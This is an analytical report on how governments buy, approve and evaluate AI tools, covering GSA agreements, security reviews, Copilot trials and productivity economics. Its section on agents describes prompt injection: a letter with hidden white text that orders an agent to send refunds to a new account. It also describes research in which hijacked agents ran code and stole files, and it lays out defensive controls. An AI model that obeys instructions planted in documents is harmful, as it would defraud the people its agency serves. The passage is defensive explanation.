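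Under the new ChatGPT and Claude deals, agencies pay for the number of tokens they use, with no minimum. An agency with few users no longer pays for idle accounts, but it can't easily predict its bill. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester warning that a few heavy users can account for most of the cost. Suppose 950 of a department's 1,000 staff each use $5 worth of tokens a month, and the other 50 run agents all day at $500 each. The monthly bill is $29,750, and 84% of it comes from 5% of the staff. GSA recommends spending limits, which protect the budget but could stop casework in the last week of the month if staff reach them early.

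In March 2026, Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, warned that the real costs of buying an AI tool at a nominal price come later, once staff have built their work around it and the agency has lost its bargaining power. She worried less about technical lock-in than about habit, and told a webinar that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account and all the projects in it.

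The new deals only partly support her. Prices rose sharply, as she expected, and FedScoop reported that a GSA official had said in August that they would "eventually increase". But the government still got large discounts for more than two years without committing to spend anything, so it evidently kept some leverage. It could credibly threaten to switch between three suppliers competing for the same customers. A single department that has trained all its staff on one product would find that harder. A percentage discount also protects a buyer only if the supplier does not raise its list price.

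GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion, and in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) Anthropic puts the saving from its new discount at $1 billion. Many agencies would probably have bought far less at full price, so these figures are weak evidence of what the programme achieved. It more clearly helped agencies move faster, by letting them try the tools before committing to a long purchase.

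### When the government falls out with a supplier

A central catalogue also lets a government remove a supplier from every agency at once. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026) traces Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon to autumn 2025, when the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal platform. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or build autonomous weapons. The Pentagon asked for wording that allowed "all lawful uses".

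On 27 February 2026 GSA removed Anthropic's products from its main catalogue and from USAi, after President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. A court paused that directive on 26 March, and GSA restored the products (GSA, 2026).

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August, partly because the government's own use of Anthropic's Mythos model made her doubt that its security concerns were sincere, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). An appeals court upheld the other, which excludes the company from military contracts, on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges were split, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ.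 To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked the court to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, written on 20 November, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing by the full court was likely because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Civilian agencies kept buying Claude in the meantime. The Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July, and GSA signed its new agreement a month after the Pentagon won in court. Civilian departments can therefore use Claude for now. But a department that relied on Claude for its casework in February would have had no notice before it disappeared from the catalogue, and could not have known that it would be back in a month. A department can protect itself by keeping a second supplier ready, but it then has to test and secure two products.

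### Security approval

American agencies must pass two security checks before they use a cloud service. The first, FedRAMP, examines the service once on behalf of the whole government. The second is an *authority to operate*, the agency's own decision that it accepts the risk of running the system. GSA tells agencies to build on authorities that other agencies have already granted, so they don't repeat the work.

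Officials designed FedRAMP and the authority to operate for software that changes rarely. Suppliers must submit a large package of evidence at the start of the FedRAMP process. An authority to operate is based on an assessment at a single moment, which must be repeated after any major change. But AI suppliers replace their models every few months. If every replacement counts as a major change, the agency will always be waiting for a review, but if none does, it may end up running a model that nobody has examined on its behalf.

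A reform called FedRAMP 20x is meant to speed up the first check. Suppliers no longer need a sponsoring agency or a separate government version of their product. This should help smaller companies most, since they struggle to find a sponsor before they have a government customer. The reform does not shorten the agency's own review.

### Why agents need a different review

A caseworker at a tax authority reads an AI assistant's draft reply before she sends it, so she has a chance to catch mistakes. An AI agent might open the taxpayer's letter, look up the taxpayer, change the record and send the reply by itself. To do this, it needs permission to use the authority's systems, and an attacker who takes control of the agent gains the same permissions.

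An attacker can manipulate an AI agent without breaking into any system, because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. For example, a fraudster could write to the tax authority and include a line in tiny white type that orders the reader to send all refunds to a new bank account. A caseworker would not see the line, but an agent might follow it. The America First Policy Institute cites research by the Commerce Department's testing centre in which attackers hijacked agents to run unauthorised code, steal sensitive files and send targeted phishing messages using the victim's contacts.

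Engineers can limit the damage without solving the underlying weakness. The authority could give the agent that reads letters no control over payments and let it pass on only a few fixed items, such as a name and a reference number. A separate program would make any change to a bank account, but only after a caseworker confirmed it. The institute says a growing body of research supports automated controls of this kind. These controls also make an agent less attractive, because a person must confirm each change.

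Reviewers have to approve an AI agent's model, permissions and data together, because the same model could be safe for summarising letters but unsafe for issuing refunds. If a manager later connects the agent to the email system, the system in use is no longer the one they approved, even though the software is unchanged. Agencies without clear guidance on such cases have delayed or abandoned their plans for agents.

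### Classified computing

Agencies can't send secret data to an ordinary commercial data centre, so they have to run the model on chips inside a facility with security accreditation, and few such facilities have the chips that AI needs. In 2025 the American military command for the Middle East, CENTCOM, acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for classified work. Its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much computing power on classified networks. At the time, commercial companies were building data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips.

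By a rough calculation, CENTCOM could run only two copies of a trillion-parameter model on 28 chips, with little memory left for its users' work. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 2,240 gigabytes, and the model takes up 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte. The chips would not be enough to retrain a model of that size on secret material.

The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to order secure data centres with at least 100,000 H100 chips or the equivalent, perhaps within 18 months and in partnership with private companies. That number matches a planned Energy Department site and the scale of recent commercial ones, but it is not an estimate of what the agencies need. Summarising intelligence reports takes far less computing power than training a frontier model, so a survey of the agencies' planned uses should come before a target.

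Tax records are sensitive but rarely classified, so the tax authority can use an approved commercial cloud. The shortage could hold back the uses that matter most to defence and intelligence agencies, whatever price GSA negotiates.

### Access to data

The assistant can't draft a useful reply without the taxpayer's records. These may be spread across several old systems, each with a different owner and different legal limits on who can see which data. Negotiating access to each system can take longer than buying the model.

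Estonia has done more than most countries to remove this delay. Since 2001 its agencies have exchanged data through a shared system called X-Road. Each agency keeps its own database, and another agency with a legal right to a record requests it through a standard, encrypted connection that logs every request. A new tool has to connect to X-Road only once, instead of to each database separately. This makes it easier to connect any product, whereas GSA made it easier to buy a particular one. Similarly, any agency can reuse the open-source parts of Bürokratt, the government's virtual assistant. However, Estonia has only about 1.3 million people, and it built X-Road before its agencies had accumulated decades of incompatible systems. X-Road also works best with orderly records such as addresses and incomes, and would not help an assistant interpret scanned letters.

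Agencies also have to control what the supplier learns. Since 19 October 2026, GSA has required a new AI clause in its contracts. Among other things, it protects "government usage context", or information about how the government uses the tool. If a tax authority's investigators ask a chatbot hundreds of questions about one type of offshore trust, the questions together reveal whom the authority is pursuing, even if no single question reveals much. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that Tillipman, who had proposed a test along these lines, welcomed the clause.

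Another part of the clause is vaguer. An executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA cut most references to these principles after two rounds of comments, but the government can still check a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Will quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and warning that people could read it in very different ways. Suppliers can't reliably test for something so vague, so a dispute over a chatbot's answers could delay a purchase long after the security team has approved it.

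### The American rules for AI in use

Two April 2025 memoranda from the White House budget office set the rules for how federal agencies buy and use AI. M-25-22, which covers buying, directs agencies to use contract terms that protect against vendor lock-in. It also bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent.

M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. It requires each agency to have a chief AI officer, who must promote adoption and oversee risk, and a board of senior officials to coordinate its AI policy. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences for people. The agency must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. A chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements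 in writing.

Under these rules, the extra duties would probably not apply to an assistant that drafts routine letters, but would apply to one that decides penalties. If the assistant recommends a penalty and the caseworker nearly always agrees, it is harder to say whether the recommendation is the principal basis for the decision. Agencies have answered this differently. Brookings found that the immigration enforcement agency classed a use as not high-impact whenever the output was not the principal basis, whereas the border agency classed similar uses as high-impact.

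Agencies must also publish a *use-case inventory*, a list of the ways they use AI. It is the best public record of federal AI, though it is uneven. Some offices listed ordinary statistical software as AI and others did not. The Defense Department doesn't have to report. Many entries have no fixed identifier, which makes it hard to follow a project from year to year. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information on how the agency was managing risk. The agencies may have managed the risks without recording how, but nobody outside can check, and the missing information evidently did not stop them from using the systems.

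### From pilot to daily work

GSA recommends starting with a small group of users and measuring the results. The tax authority might give the assistant to 50 caseworkers for three months and compare how long taxpayers wait for replies from them and from similar teams without it. If an American agency also wanted to ask taxpayers whether the letters were clear, it might need advance approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which covers many surveys of the public. Approval can take six to nine months, so the pilot might end long before the survey could begin.

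Nearly 60% of the federal AI uses with a known status were still in a pilot or at an earlier stage in 2025. Contractors were involved in 72% of the systems in full use but only about half of those still in preparation. Brookings suggests that agencies may be building more systems themselves than they used to, or that they may be able to build prototypes but not run them at scale. If the second explanation is right, agencies need engineers who can maintain systems as well as build them.

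Support from managers also matters. Technologists who had successfully expanded their pilots told Brookings that a supervisor had explicitly allowed them to experiment, sometimes with a White House directive to justify it. The Trump administration may have weakened that support by linking AI to job cuts, because staff have little reason to make a tool work if they expect it to replace them.

The last step is to change how the work is organised. If the assistant halves the time it takes to draft a letter, but every letter still waits a week for a supervisor's signature, taxpayers will hardly notice. The authority would have to decide which letters no longer need a signature and move supervisors to the difficult cases. Neither a software supplier nor a caseworker can make those decisions.

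### Three ways to organise adoption

Someone has to choose which tools to introduce and push them through all these steps. In Re:State's *The Scaling State* (2026), which Accenture supported, Hill describes three options for who that should be.

One approach is for a central team to choose the uses and build the tools. In Britain, the Government Digital Service and the Incubator for AI, a team of specialists that joined it in 2025, do this. The digital service writes guidance on buying and using AI. The incubator's products include Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes, and Extract, which turns old planning documents into digital data. The digital service also helps teams test AI in real services through the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, according to the UK government's *Harness the power of AI for the public good*.

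Central teams make good use of scarce experts. Every department runs consultations, so it makes sense to build Consult once. But central specialists don't know why a particular tax office handles late appeals the way it does, and they have no power to change it. Re:State calls the usual result "pilotitis", a growing number of trials that never change a department's main work.

Departments can instead give everyone access and let staff find their own uses, which is roughly what the $1 deals did. This is quick, and caseworkers know their own tasks better than any central team. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved, so providing an approved tool at least keeps the data somewhere safe. However, staff who speed up their own drafting still can't remove the requirement for a supervisor's signature.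 Hill expects the time saved to make their day slightly easier without changing staffing or service.

Hill prefers a third arrangement, "middle-out". Central government pays for technical teams, but they work inside departments and have the authority to decide where AI would help most. They get more central funding as they show results. In the tax authority, such a team could sit with the caseworkers, discover that signatures cause the delay, and have enough standing to get the rule changed. Hill says a fellowship run from the Prime Minister's office already works this way on a small scale.

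The argument for embedded teams is persuasive because such teams combine technical skill with knowledge of the work. But the evidence is thin, since one small fellowship cannot show that the model would work across dozens of departments, all competing for the same few engineers. Teams that must show results to keep their funding may also choose easy projects over important ones, and a department that did not pay for a tool may let it lapse when central funding ends. The paper calls for large-scale change, so Accenture's support for it is a reason for some caution, although in-house teams would not obviously bring consultants more work.

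The three arrangements suit different tools, so a government can use more than one. It can give everyone a general chatbot and supply the tools that every department needs from the centre. An embedded team can add the most in casework, provided that the centre pays for the right results. The tax authority's team, for example, would have a reason to change the signature rule if its next round of funding depended on how long taxpayers wait for a correct reply, but not if it depended on reporting minutes saved at the keyboard.

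## What the evidence says about public-sector use of AI

Governments have mostly judged AI by how much time it saves officials. As a result, they know roughly how many officials use it and how much time those officials think they save, but much less about whether the public gets quicker or more accurate decisions.

### How many agencies and officials use AI

Brookings found that 21 US federal agencies listed AI uses in 2023 and 41 did in 2025. The number of listed uses rose fivefold, to more than 3,600. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the total in each of the past three years. In 2025 the average large agency listed 211 uses, compared with 48 for the average medium-sized agency and five for the average small one. Small agencies should have shorter lists because they do fewer kinds of work, but the large agencies' share of all uses also rose from 69% to 76% in a single year.

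An inventory counts projects rather than people or results. A transcription tool with a dozen users counts the same as a system that helps process millions of benefit claims. Totals also rise when more agencies report. In New Zealand, digital.govt.nz published 108 uses from 37 agencies in 2024. The following year, its *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* listed 272 uses from 70 agencies, after officials sent the survey to a wider range of organisations. The average per agency rose only from 2.9 to 3.9, so most of the apparent growth came from more agencies responding.

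Inventories also miss the AI that staff use on their own initiative, which surveys can pick up. In the Re:State survey that Hill reported, 30% of British civil servants used AI at work, many of them with tools their department had not supplied. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between the tools staff use and those their employers supply in a survey of 3,362 public workers in March 2025.

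| Region | Workers who had used generative AI at work | Workers who said their organisation had adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 55% | 36% |
| Seven EU countries | 65% | 19% |
| United States | 70% | 32% |
| South Africa | 84% | just over 50% |

The British figure for generative AI has risen from 22% in 2023 and is much higher than Re:State's 30%, but the two surveys covered different people. Esnaashari and colleagues included teachers and nurses as well as civil servants, and counted people who had tried generative AI and given it up. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, whose members are probably more comfortable with technology than most public workers. They also did not weight the answers to match each country's workforce. The gap between individual and official use is more reliable than either number, because it appeared in all four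 regions and almost every profession.

Most of this use is office work. More than 70% of the generative AI users wrote emails with it, and users in every profession used it least for dealing directly with the public. A high share of a department's staff could therefore use AI without the public noticing any difference.

In the British government's annual staff survey, 27% of civil servants said AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. Civil Service World's *People Survey 2025* broke the answers down by department. At least half the staff at the Treasury reported saving an hour or more, compared with 22% at both the tax authority, HMRC, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, and 6.5% at the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service. Departments that do a lot of casework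 were near the bottom, perhaps because their frontline staff had less access to AI tools or because the tools suited their work less well.

### The main trials

Trials should be better evidence than surveys, because the evaluators know who had the tool and for how long. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the largest British trial, which tested Microsoft's assistant in 12 organisations. Two of the 12 also published their own evaluations: the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) and the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) reports the results of a separate trial that gave programmers assistants that suggest code. Australia tested Copilot earlier, in the first half of 2024.

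| Trial | Licences | Evidence on time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government, Copilot, September to December 2024 | 20,000 | 7,115 users' own estimates | 26 minutes saved a day |
| DWP, Copilot, October 2024 to March 2025 | 3,549 | Survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Business and Trade, Copilot, October to December 2024 | 1,000 | 300 week-long diaries and 11 observed sessions | Savings on most tasks, but no robust evidence of higher productivity |
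| Australian government, Copilot, January to June 2024 | over 5,765 | Surveys and interviews | About an hour a day on summaries, first drafts and searches |
| British government, coding assistants, November 2024 to February 2025 | 2,500 | 424 users' own estimates | 56 minutes saved a day |

Users liked the tools in all of these trials. In the British government's Copilot trial, 82% of users did not want to go back to working without it. The evaluations agreed fairly well about where it helped. Users praised it for summarising documents and meetings and for drafting text, but complained about how it handled spreadsheets and subjects that needed a lot of context.

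Some of the clearest benefits went to people with disabilities. Because Copilot kept a record of meetings, a deaf or hard-of-hearing official could take a sip of water without worrying about missing something. At the Department for Business and Trade, neurodiverse users were more likely than others to recommend the tool. The evaluators tested many groups without correcting for the number of tests, so this difference could be due to chance, but interviews in both departments supported it. Average time saved does not measure these benefits.

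### Why the results differ

Hill points out that the three British evaluations of Copilot had different results even though they tested the same software, and concludes that how departments introduce it matters a great deal. That may well be true, but these trials can't show it, because the evaluators measured different things. Both departments were also part of the government-wide trial, so some of the same people probably appear in two evaluations.

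In the government-wide trial, users estimated their daily time savings by choosing a range, from under five minutes to more than an hour. The evaluators used the midpoint of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. Only 17% of respondents noticed no clear saving. But respondents used Copilot more than non-respondents did. Just 2% of respondents never used it, while Microsoft's records showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If all non-respondents had saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 users would have been about nine minutes. The true figure is probably between nine and 26 minutes, provided that respondents judged their savings correctly.

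DWP tried to correct for some of these problems by comparing users with non-users in similar jobs. The raw difference between the groups was 10 minutes. It stayed at 10 to 12 minutes after the analysts adjusted for grade, age, job and health, and rose to 19 when they also adjusted for interest in AI. They reasoned that enthusiasts without Copilot would spend longer than other people on these tasks, which would hide part of Copilot's effect. This is possible, but DWP asked people how interested they had been in Copilot only after they had used it for months. Users who had come to like it might have wrongly remembered being keen from the start, in which case the adjustment could have made the estimate less accurate.

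It is also unclear whether DWP's 19 minutes is a total for the day. The evaluators estimated a separate saving for each of eight tasks, from nine minutes on meeting notes to 26 on searching for information. These savings average 19 minutes and add up to 155. Few officials do all eight tasks every day. The daily total could still be higher than 19 minutes if the individual estimates are right, but they probably are not, because a combined saving of more than two and a half hours is hard to believe. The 19 minutes is therefore not directly comparable with the government-wide figure of 26 minutes.

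The Department for Business and Trade asked users to record each task they did with Copilot for a week and to estimate how long it would have taken without it. The evaluators then counted the time as lost if the user had thrown the output away or had done the task only because Copilot was available. This adjustment turned an average saving of an hour and a half on generating an image into a loss of half an hour, and cut the saving on data analysis from two hours to about 35 minutes. Drafting a document still saved 1.3 hours.

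Multiplying these adjusted savings by the number of times people recorded each task gives roughly two hours per diarist for the week, or about 25 minutes a working day, which is a rough estimate but close to the government-wide result. The department reached a more cautious conclusion mainly because it asked whether the time saved made anyone more productive, which is a harder question. It found no robust evidence that it did, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. But productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, and the evaluators collected little data on it and consulted only six such colleagues, so the result does not prove that Copilot had no effect.

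None of the trials in the table gave licences to a fully random group. DWP gave them to volunteers and staff nominated by colleagues. The Department for Business and Trade gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff and found them as satisfied as the volunteers. But only 18% of the diaries came from this group, so its members were about half as likely as volunteers to return one, and those who found Copilot useless may not have bothered.

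Nobody measured how long people's work took before they had Copilot. Respondents had to remember or imagine it, which is difficult for tasks that vary as much as writing an email. They may also have left out the time they spent checking. One DWP user had to go back and check whether search results were relevant, and thought it would have been better to do the work by hand from the start.

The coding trial had more objective data, which suggest that users' estimates of the time they saved were optimistic. Programmers accepted 15.8% of the lines of code that GitHub Copilot suggested, and only 39% of survey respondents said they had put its code into their projects. The low acceptance rate does not rule out a saving of 56 minutes, because an assistant can also save time by explaining an error or finding an example. But the evaluators warned that users may have counted the same minutes under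 more than one task.

Some problems would have made the results too low. Christmas interrupted the British trials, some licences arrived late, and people had little time to learn the tools. Some people may also have used the tools less because they expected to lose access after a few months. A permanent rollout might therefore produce larger savings per user, though it would also reach people who had never wanted the tools.

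### Tests with random assignment

A randomised trial assigns a tool by chance, so enthusiasts can't choose to be the ones who get it, and the groups should be similar in everything else. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 143 volunteers at the Central Bank of Ireland. Each volunteer chose to work on either documents or data and did a first task unaided as a baseline. Half then received a tool built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a second task. The markers did not know who had used AI.

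On questions about an insurance company's report, people with the tool scored 17% higher and finished in 33 minutes instead of 50. Those who had done worst on the first task improved most. On questions about a large insurance dataset, people with the tool scored 12% lower and were not significantly faster. The scores are better evidence than the completion times because participants timed themselves.

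The effect also varied within the document task. People with the tool did well when the answer was in one part of the report, and worse when they had to combine information from throughout it. For a tax caseworker, the first kind of task might be finding the date in a letter, and the second might be working out what a taxpayer has argued over three years of correspondence.

The Department for Business and Trade's observed sessions showed a similar pattern. Six people with Copilot and five without did short exercises, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in less than a third of the time. In Excel, they took 25 minutes and averaged 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while those without Copilot took about 20½ minutes and averaged 2.7. Copilot users made slides faster but much less accurately.

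Eleven people are too few for these averages to be reliable. Still, the spreadsheet result matters because it contradicts the diaries, which showed a time saving on data analysis even after the evaluators' adjustments. If people can believe a tool saves them time on a task where it slows them down, self-reports may be wrong about whether there is any saving at all. The Irish experiment, with far more people, also found no time saving on data tasks.

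### From minutes saved to value for money

Suppose that officials really do save 26 minutes a day. A department still has to work out what those minutes are worth:

Net value per user per year = (m ÷ 60) × D × c × s − L

Here m is the minutes saved per day, D is the working days per year, c is the hourly cost of staff time, s is the share of the saved time that goes to useful work, and L is the yearly cost of the licence. The government-wide evaluation gives neither a licence price nor a staff cost, so this calculation assumes 225 working days, £30 an hour including pension and other employment costs, and £300 a year for the licence.

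At 26 minutes a day, a user saves 97.5 hours a year, worth £2,925 if all of it goes to useful work. If half does, the net value is £1,162.50 after subtracting the £300 cost of the licence. The licence breaks even if about 10% of the saved time goes to useful work (£300 ÷ £2,925).

| Minutes saved a day | Hours saved a year | Value if all the time is useful | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 97.5 | £2,925 | 10% |
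| 19 | 71 | £2,138 | 14% |
| 9 | 34 | £1,013 | 30% |
| 5 | 19 | £563 | 53% |
| 2 | 7.5 | £225 | cannot break even |

On these assumptions, a licence is worth its price even if users greatly overestimate their savings. Its value is doubtful only for people who hardly use it, so a department could save money by taking licences back from the 20% or so who use them little or not at all.

The formula leaves out training, technical support and mistakes. If each user makes one extra mistake a year that takes colleagues ten hours to correct, that costs another £300, and the break-even share at 26 minutes doubles to 21%. A taxpayer wrongly given a penalty would also lose time and money, which the department's accounts don't include.

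The UK government presented its findings on time saved as part of an effort to save £45 billion, while acknowledging in a note that participants had estimated the time themselves. But time saved does not reduce spending until a department does more work with the same staff or the same work with fewer. Seventeen people who each save 26 minutes free up the equivalent of one working day, but in short stretches spread over 17 jobs. Managers would have to move whole tasks from one person to another before they could cut a post or open a new one.

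Evaluators know least about s, the share of saved time that goes to useful work. The Government Digital Service could not establish how its participants spent the time. At DWP, 89% of those who answered said they used it for other work, but the survey did not show how much that work was worth. Some officials at the Department for Business and Trade used it to take a walk at lunchtime, which may have benefited them but did not speed up public services.

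Higher expectations of staff would be one sign that employers are getting some of the benefit of AI. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, about 80% of generative AI users said that it had made them more productive, but fewer than 20% in Britain, the EU and the United States said that it had raised what was expected of them. In South Africa, more than half said so. The researchers worried that higher demands could take up all the time that workers save. For taxpayers, the low figures in Britain, the EU and the United States are the greater concern, because they suggest that most public bodies there have not changed their plans or targets.

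### Newer evidence and stronger models

The trials in late 2024 tested models far weaker than today's. Since early 2025, the time horizon of the best models has grown from about an hour to about a working week. Poor results with spreadsheets in 2024 are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle the same spreadsheets in 2026. Findings about people will probably hold for longer, because users of a better model can still misjudge how much time it saves them, and supervisors still take just as long to sign off on work.

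Official evaluations are published too slowly to keep up with the products they test. The Department for Work and Pensions published its results ten months after its trial ended. The Department for Business and Trade tested the Redbox tool from December 2024 to March 2025, and its report, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), came out in September 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. A department that waited for it would have been choosing among quite different products. A two-page note within a month, with the full analysis to follow, would have been more useful to buyers.

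Some newer studies have measured output instead of asking workers how much time they save. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) compares two Brazilian government units before and after they adopted AI along with a structured method for using it. One unit, an internal control office, produced almost the same number of documents per case as before (2.78 compared with 2.77) but took less time. It used the freed time to clear its backlog and do more preventive work, and it issued 664% more advisory notices.

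This is much closer to what a tax authority needs to know, because the public can notice a shorter backlog. But neither unit had a comparison group. The control office had also been through an emergency in August 2023, when staff worked on their days off to finish 69 adjudications before legal time limits expired, so some improvement was likely afterwards with or without AI. The new working method and the AI were also introduced together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

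For tools that the public uses directly, accuracy, speed, safety and trust matter more than staff time. The British government measured all four in two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions about services such as tax, benefits and visas. More than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). A wrong but convincing answer about a benefit could cost someone money. It would also help to know how many people still had to telephone afterwards.

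The public sector has much less evidence on AI agents. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) showed that a randomised trial is feasible, though outside government. Researchers gave some IT administrators an agent that suggested rules for who may log in to a system, gave others no help, and compared their speed and accuracy. A tax authority could similarly assign incoming appeals at random to teams with and without an agent. It would then measure how many appeals each team decided correctly, how long taxpayers waited, and how many decisions a tribunal later overturned. Tribunal results might take a year or more to arrive, so the authority would have to record which version of the model handled each case.

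### How earlier government technology turned out

British public service productivity grew by only 0.2% a year from 1997 to 2019, according to official statistics cited by Esnaashari and colleagues. The total gain was about 4.5% over 22 years in which departments moved much of their work online. Productivity might have fallen without the technology, and statisticians find the quality of public services hard to measure, so the figure does not prove that the technology was useless. But it is a reason to doubt that a popular new tool will noticeably raise national public service productivity by itself.

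Online tax filing is one of the successes. British taxpayers have been able to file their annual self-assessment returns online since 2000. Few did so at first, and in 2002 the tax authority had to suspend the service after some users saw other people's details, though people could still file on paper. In 2008 the authority brought the paper deadline forward to October and left the online deadline at the end of January, which gave people a strong reason to switch. About 97% of returns are now filed online.

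Filing tax returns online was faster, and it also sent taxpayers' figures straight into the authority's system, so staff no longer had to type them in. The software could catch faulty arithmetic before a return was submitted. Officials could easily measure uptake as the share of returns filed online. The switch still took well over a decade, even though the task was well defined and the deadline favoured online filing.

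The National Programme for IT in England's health service began in 2002 and aimed to give every patient an electronic record that hospitals and family doctors could share. Central officials signed ten-year contracts with a few large suppliers for software that in some cases did not exist yet, and hospitals had little say in what they would get. Two of the four main suppliers left early. The government announced in 2011 that it was dismantling the programme, and in 2013 a parliamentary committee put the expected cost at £9.8 billion, with some bills still to come. Some parts worked, including a national network and digital storage for X-rays. These had narrower aims and did not require every hospital to reorganise its records in the same way.

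The two cases differ in ways that matter for AI. The tax authority could improve its service while people still had an alternative, and it changed the rules once the service worked. The health programme settled on its design and suppliers before it learned what hospitals needed. Because the cases were picked for their contrast, they can't show how often government technology succeeds.

Chat assistants are fairly safe in this respect. A department can try one for a few months and cancel, so the most likely failure is a tool that is pleasant to use but changes little. An AI system that decides tax appeals under a five-year contract carries more of the health programme's risks, because the authority would have to commit before it knew how well the system worked, and might later have too few experienced caseworkers to return to the old way.

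## How AI spreads through an economy, and how governments measure it

Hospitals, tax offices and private firms all gain little from new software until they change how they work. Governments can count the firms that use AI fairly easily. It is much harder to count those that have reorganised around it, though reorganisation matters more for productivity and jobs.

### Electric motors and the factories built for them

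A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity or computing, is useful in most industries and pays off fully only after people reorganise work around it. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists at the time were puzzled that measured productivity was growing slowly even though companies had bought so many computers. David suggested that they look at the history of electricity.

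New York and London had power stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around it. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged, according to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*.

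The bigger gain came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed the shafts and belts, so builders could put everything on one floor and place the machines in the order of the work. Workers could also stop one machine without stopping the others. But few owners wanted to tear down a sound building, and managers had to learn how to run the new kind of factory. It took until around 1920 for electric motors to supply about half of factory power. Manufacturing productivity growth accelerated during the 1920s, four decades after the first power stations. David calculated that the growth of motor capacity accounted statistically for about half of the acceleration.

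An insurer that gives its claims handlers a chatbot but keeps the same forms, queues and approvals has done much the same as the factory owner who bought one large motor. The comparison has limits, and David accepted the same about computers in *Computer and Dynamo*, an earlier version of the paper. A firm can change an approval rule in a week, whereas a factory building lasts for decades, though it may still take years to work out which rules to change.

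### The productivity J-curve

Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology spend heavily on training, new procedures and better data before this reorganisation brings in any money. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, shows that this can distort official statistics, because statisticians count the staff who do the work as an input but mostly do not count what they produce as an asset.

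Suppose a firm with 100 staff sells £10 million of services a year, or £100,000 per person. Ten of the staff then spend a year redesigning how the firm operates instead of doing their usual work, and sales fall to £9 million. Measured productivity falls by 10%, even if the new procedures are worth the £1 million they cost. The ten people then return to their usual work and sales rise to £11.5 million. Part of that increase is a return on the earlier investment, but all of it appears in the statistics as greater efficiency. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

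Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to computers. Once they allowed for the hidden investment that went with hardware and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. They inferred the size of that investment from stock market values, which can also reflect misplaced optimism.

Anyone can use the J-curve to excuse a disappointing technology, because productivity is low at first whether gains come later or never. Evidence that firms are making the investments the J-curve assumes would help distinguish the two cases. The US Census Bureau now asks firms whether they have trained staff, changed workflows or bought new technology because of AI.

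National productivity figures are too imprecise to show AI's effect on productivity soon. A Brookings briefing (2026) notes that American statisticians revised their count of jobs in March 2025 down by 898,000. That is about 0.6% of all payroll jobs, so if the estimate of output stayed the same, output per job was about 0.6% higher than previously thought. One forecast in the briefing is that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years.

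### The shape of adoption

The share of firms using a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow while there are few users to learn from, speeds up as examples multiply, and slows again when few potential users remain. The standard formula is:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

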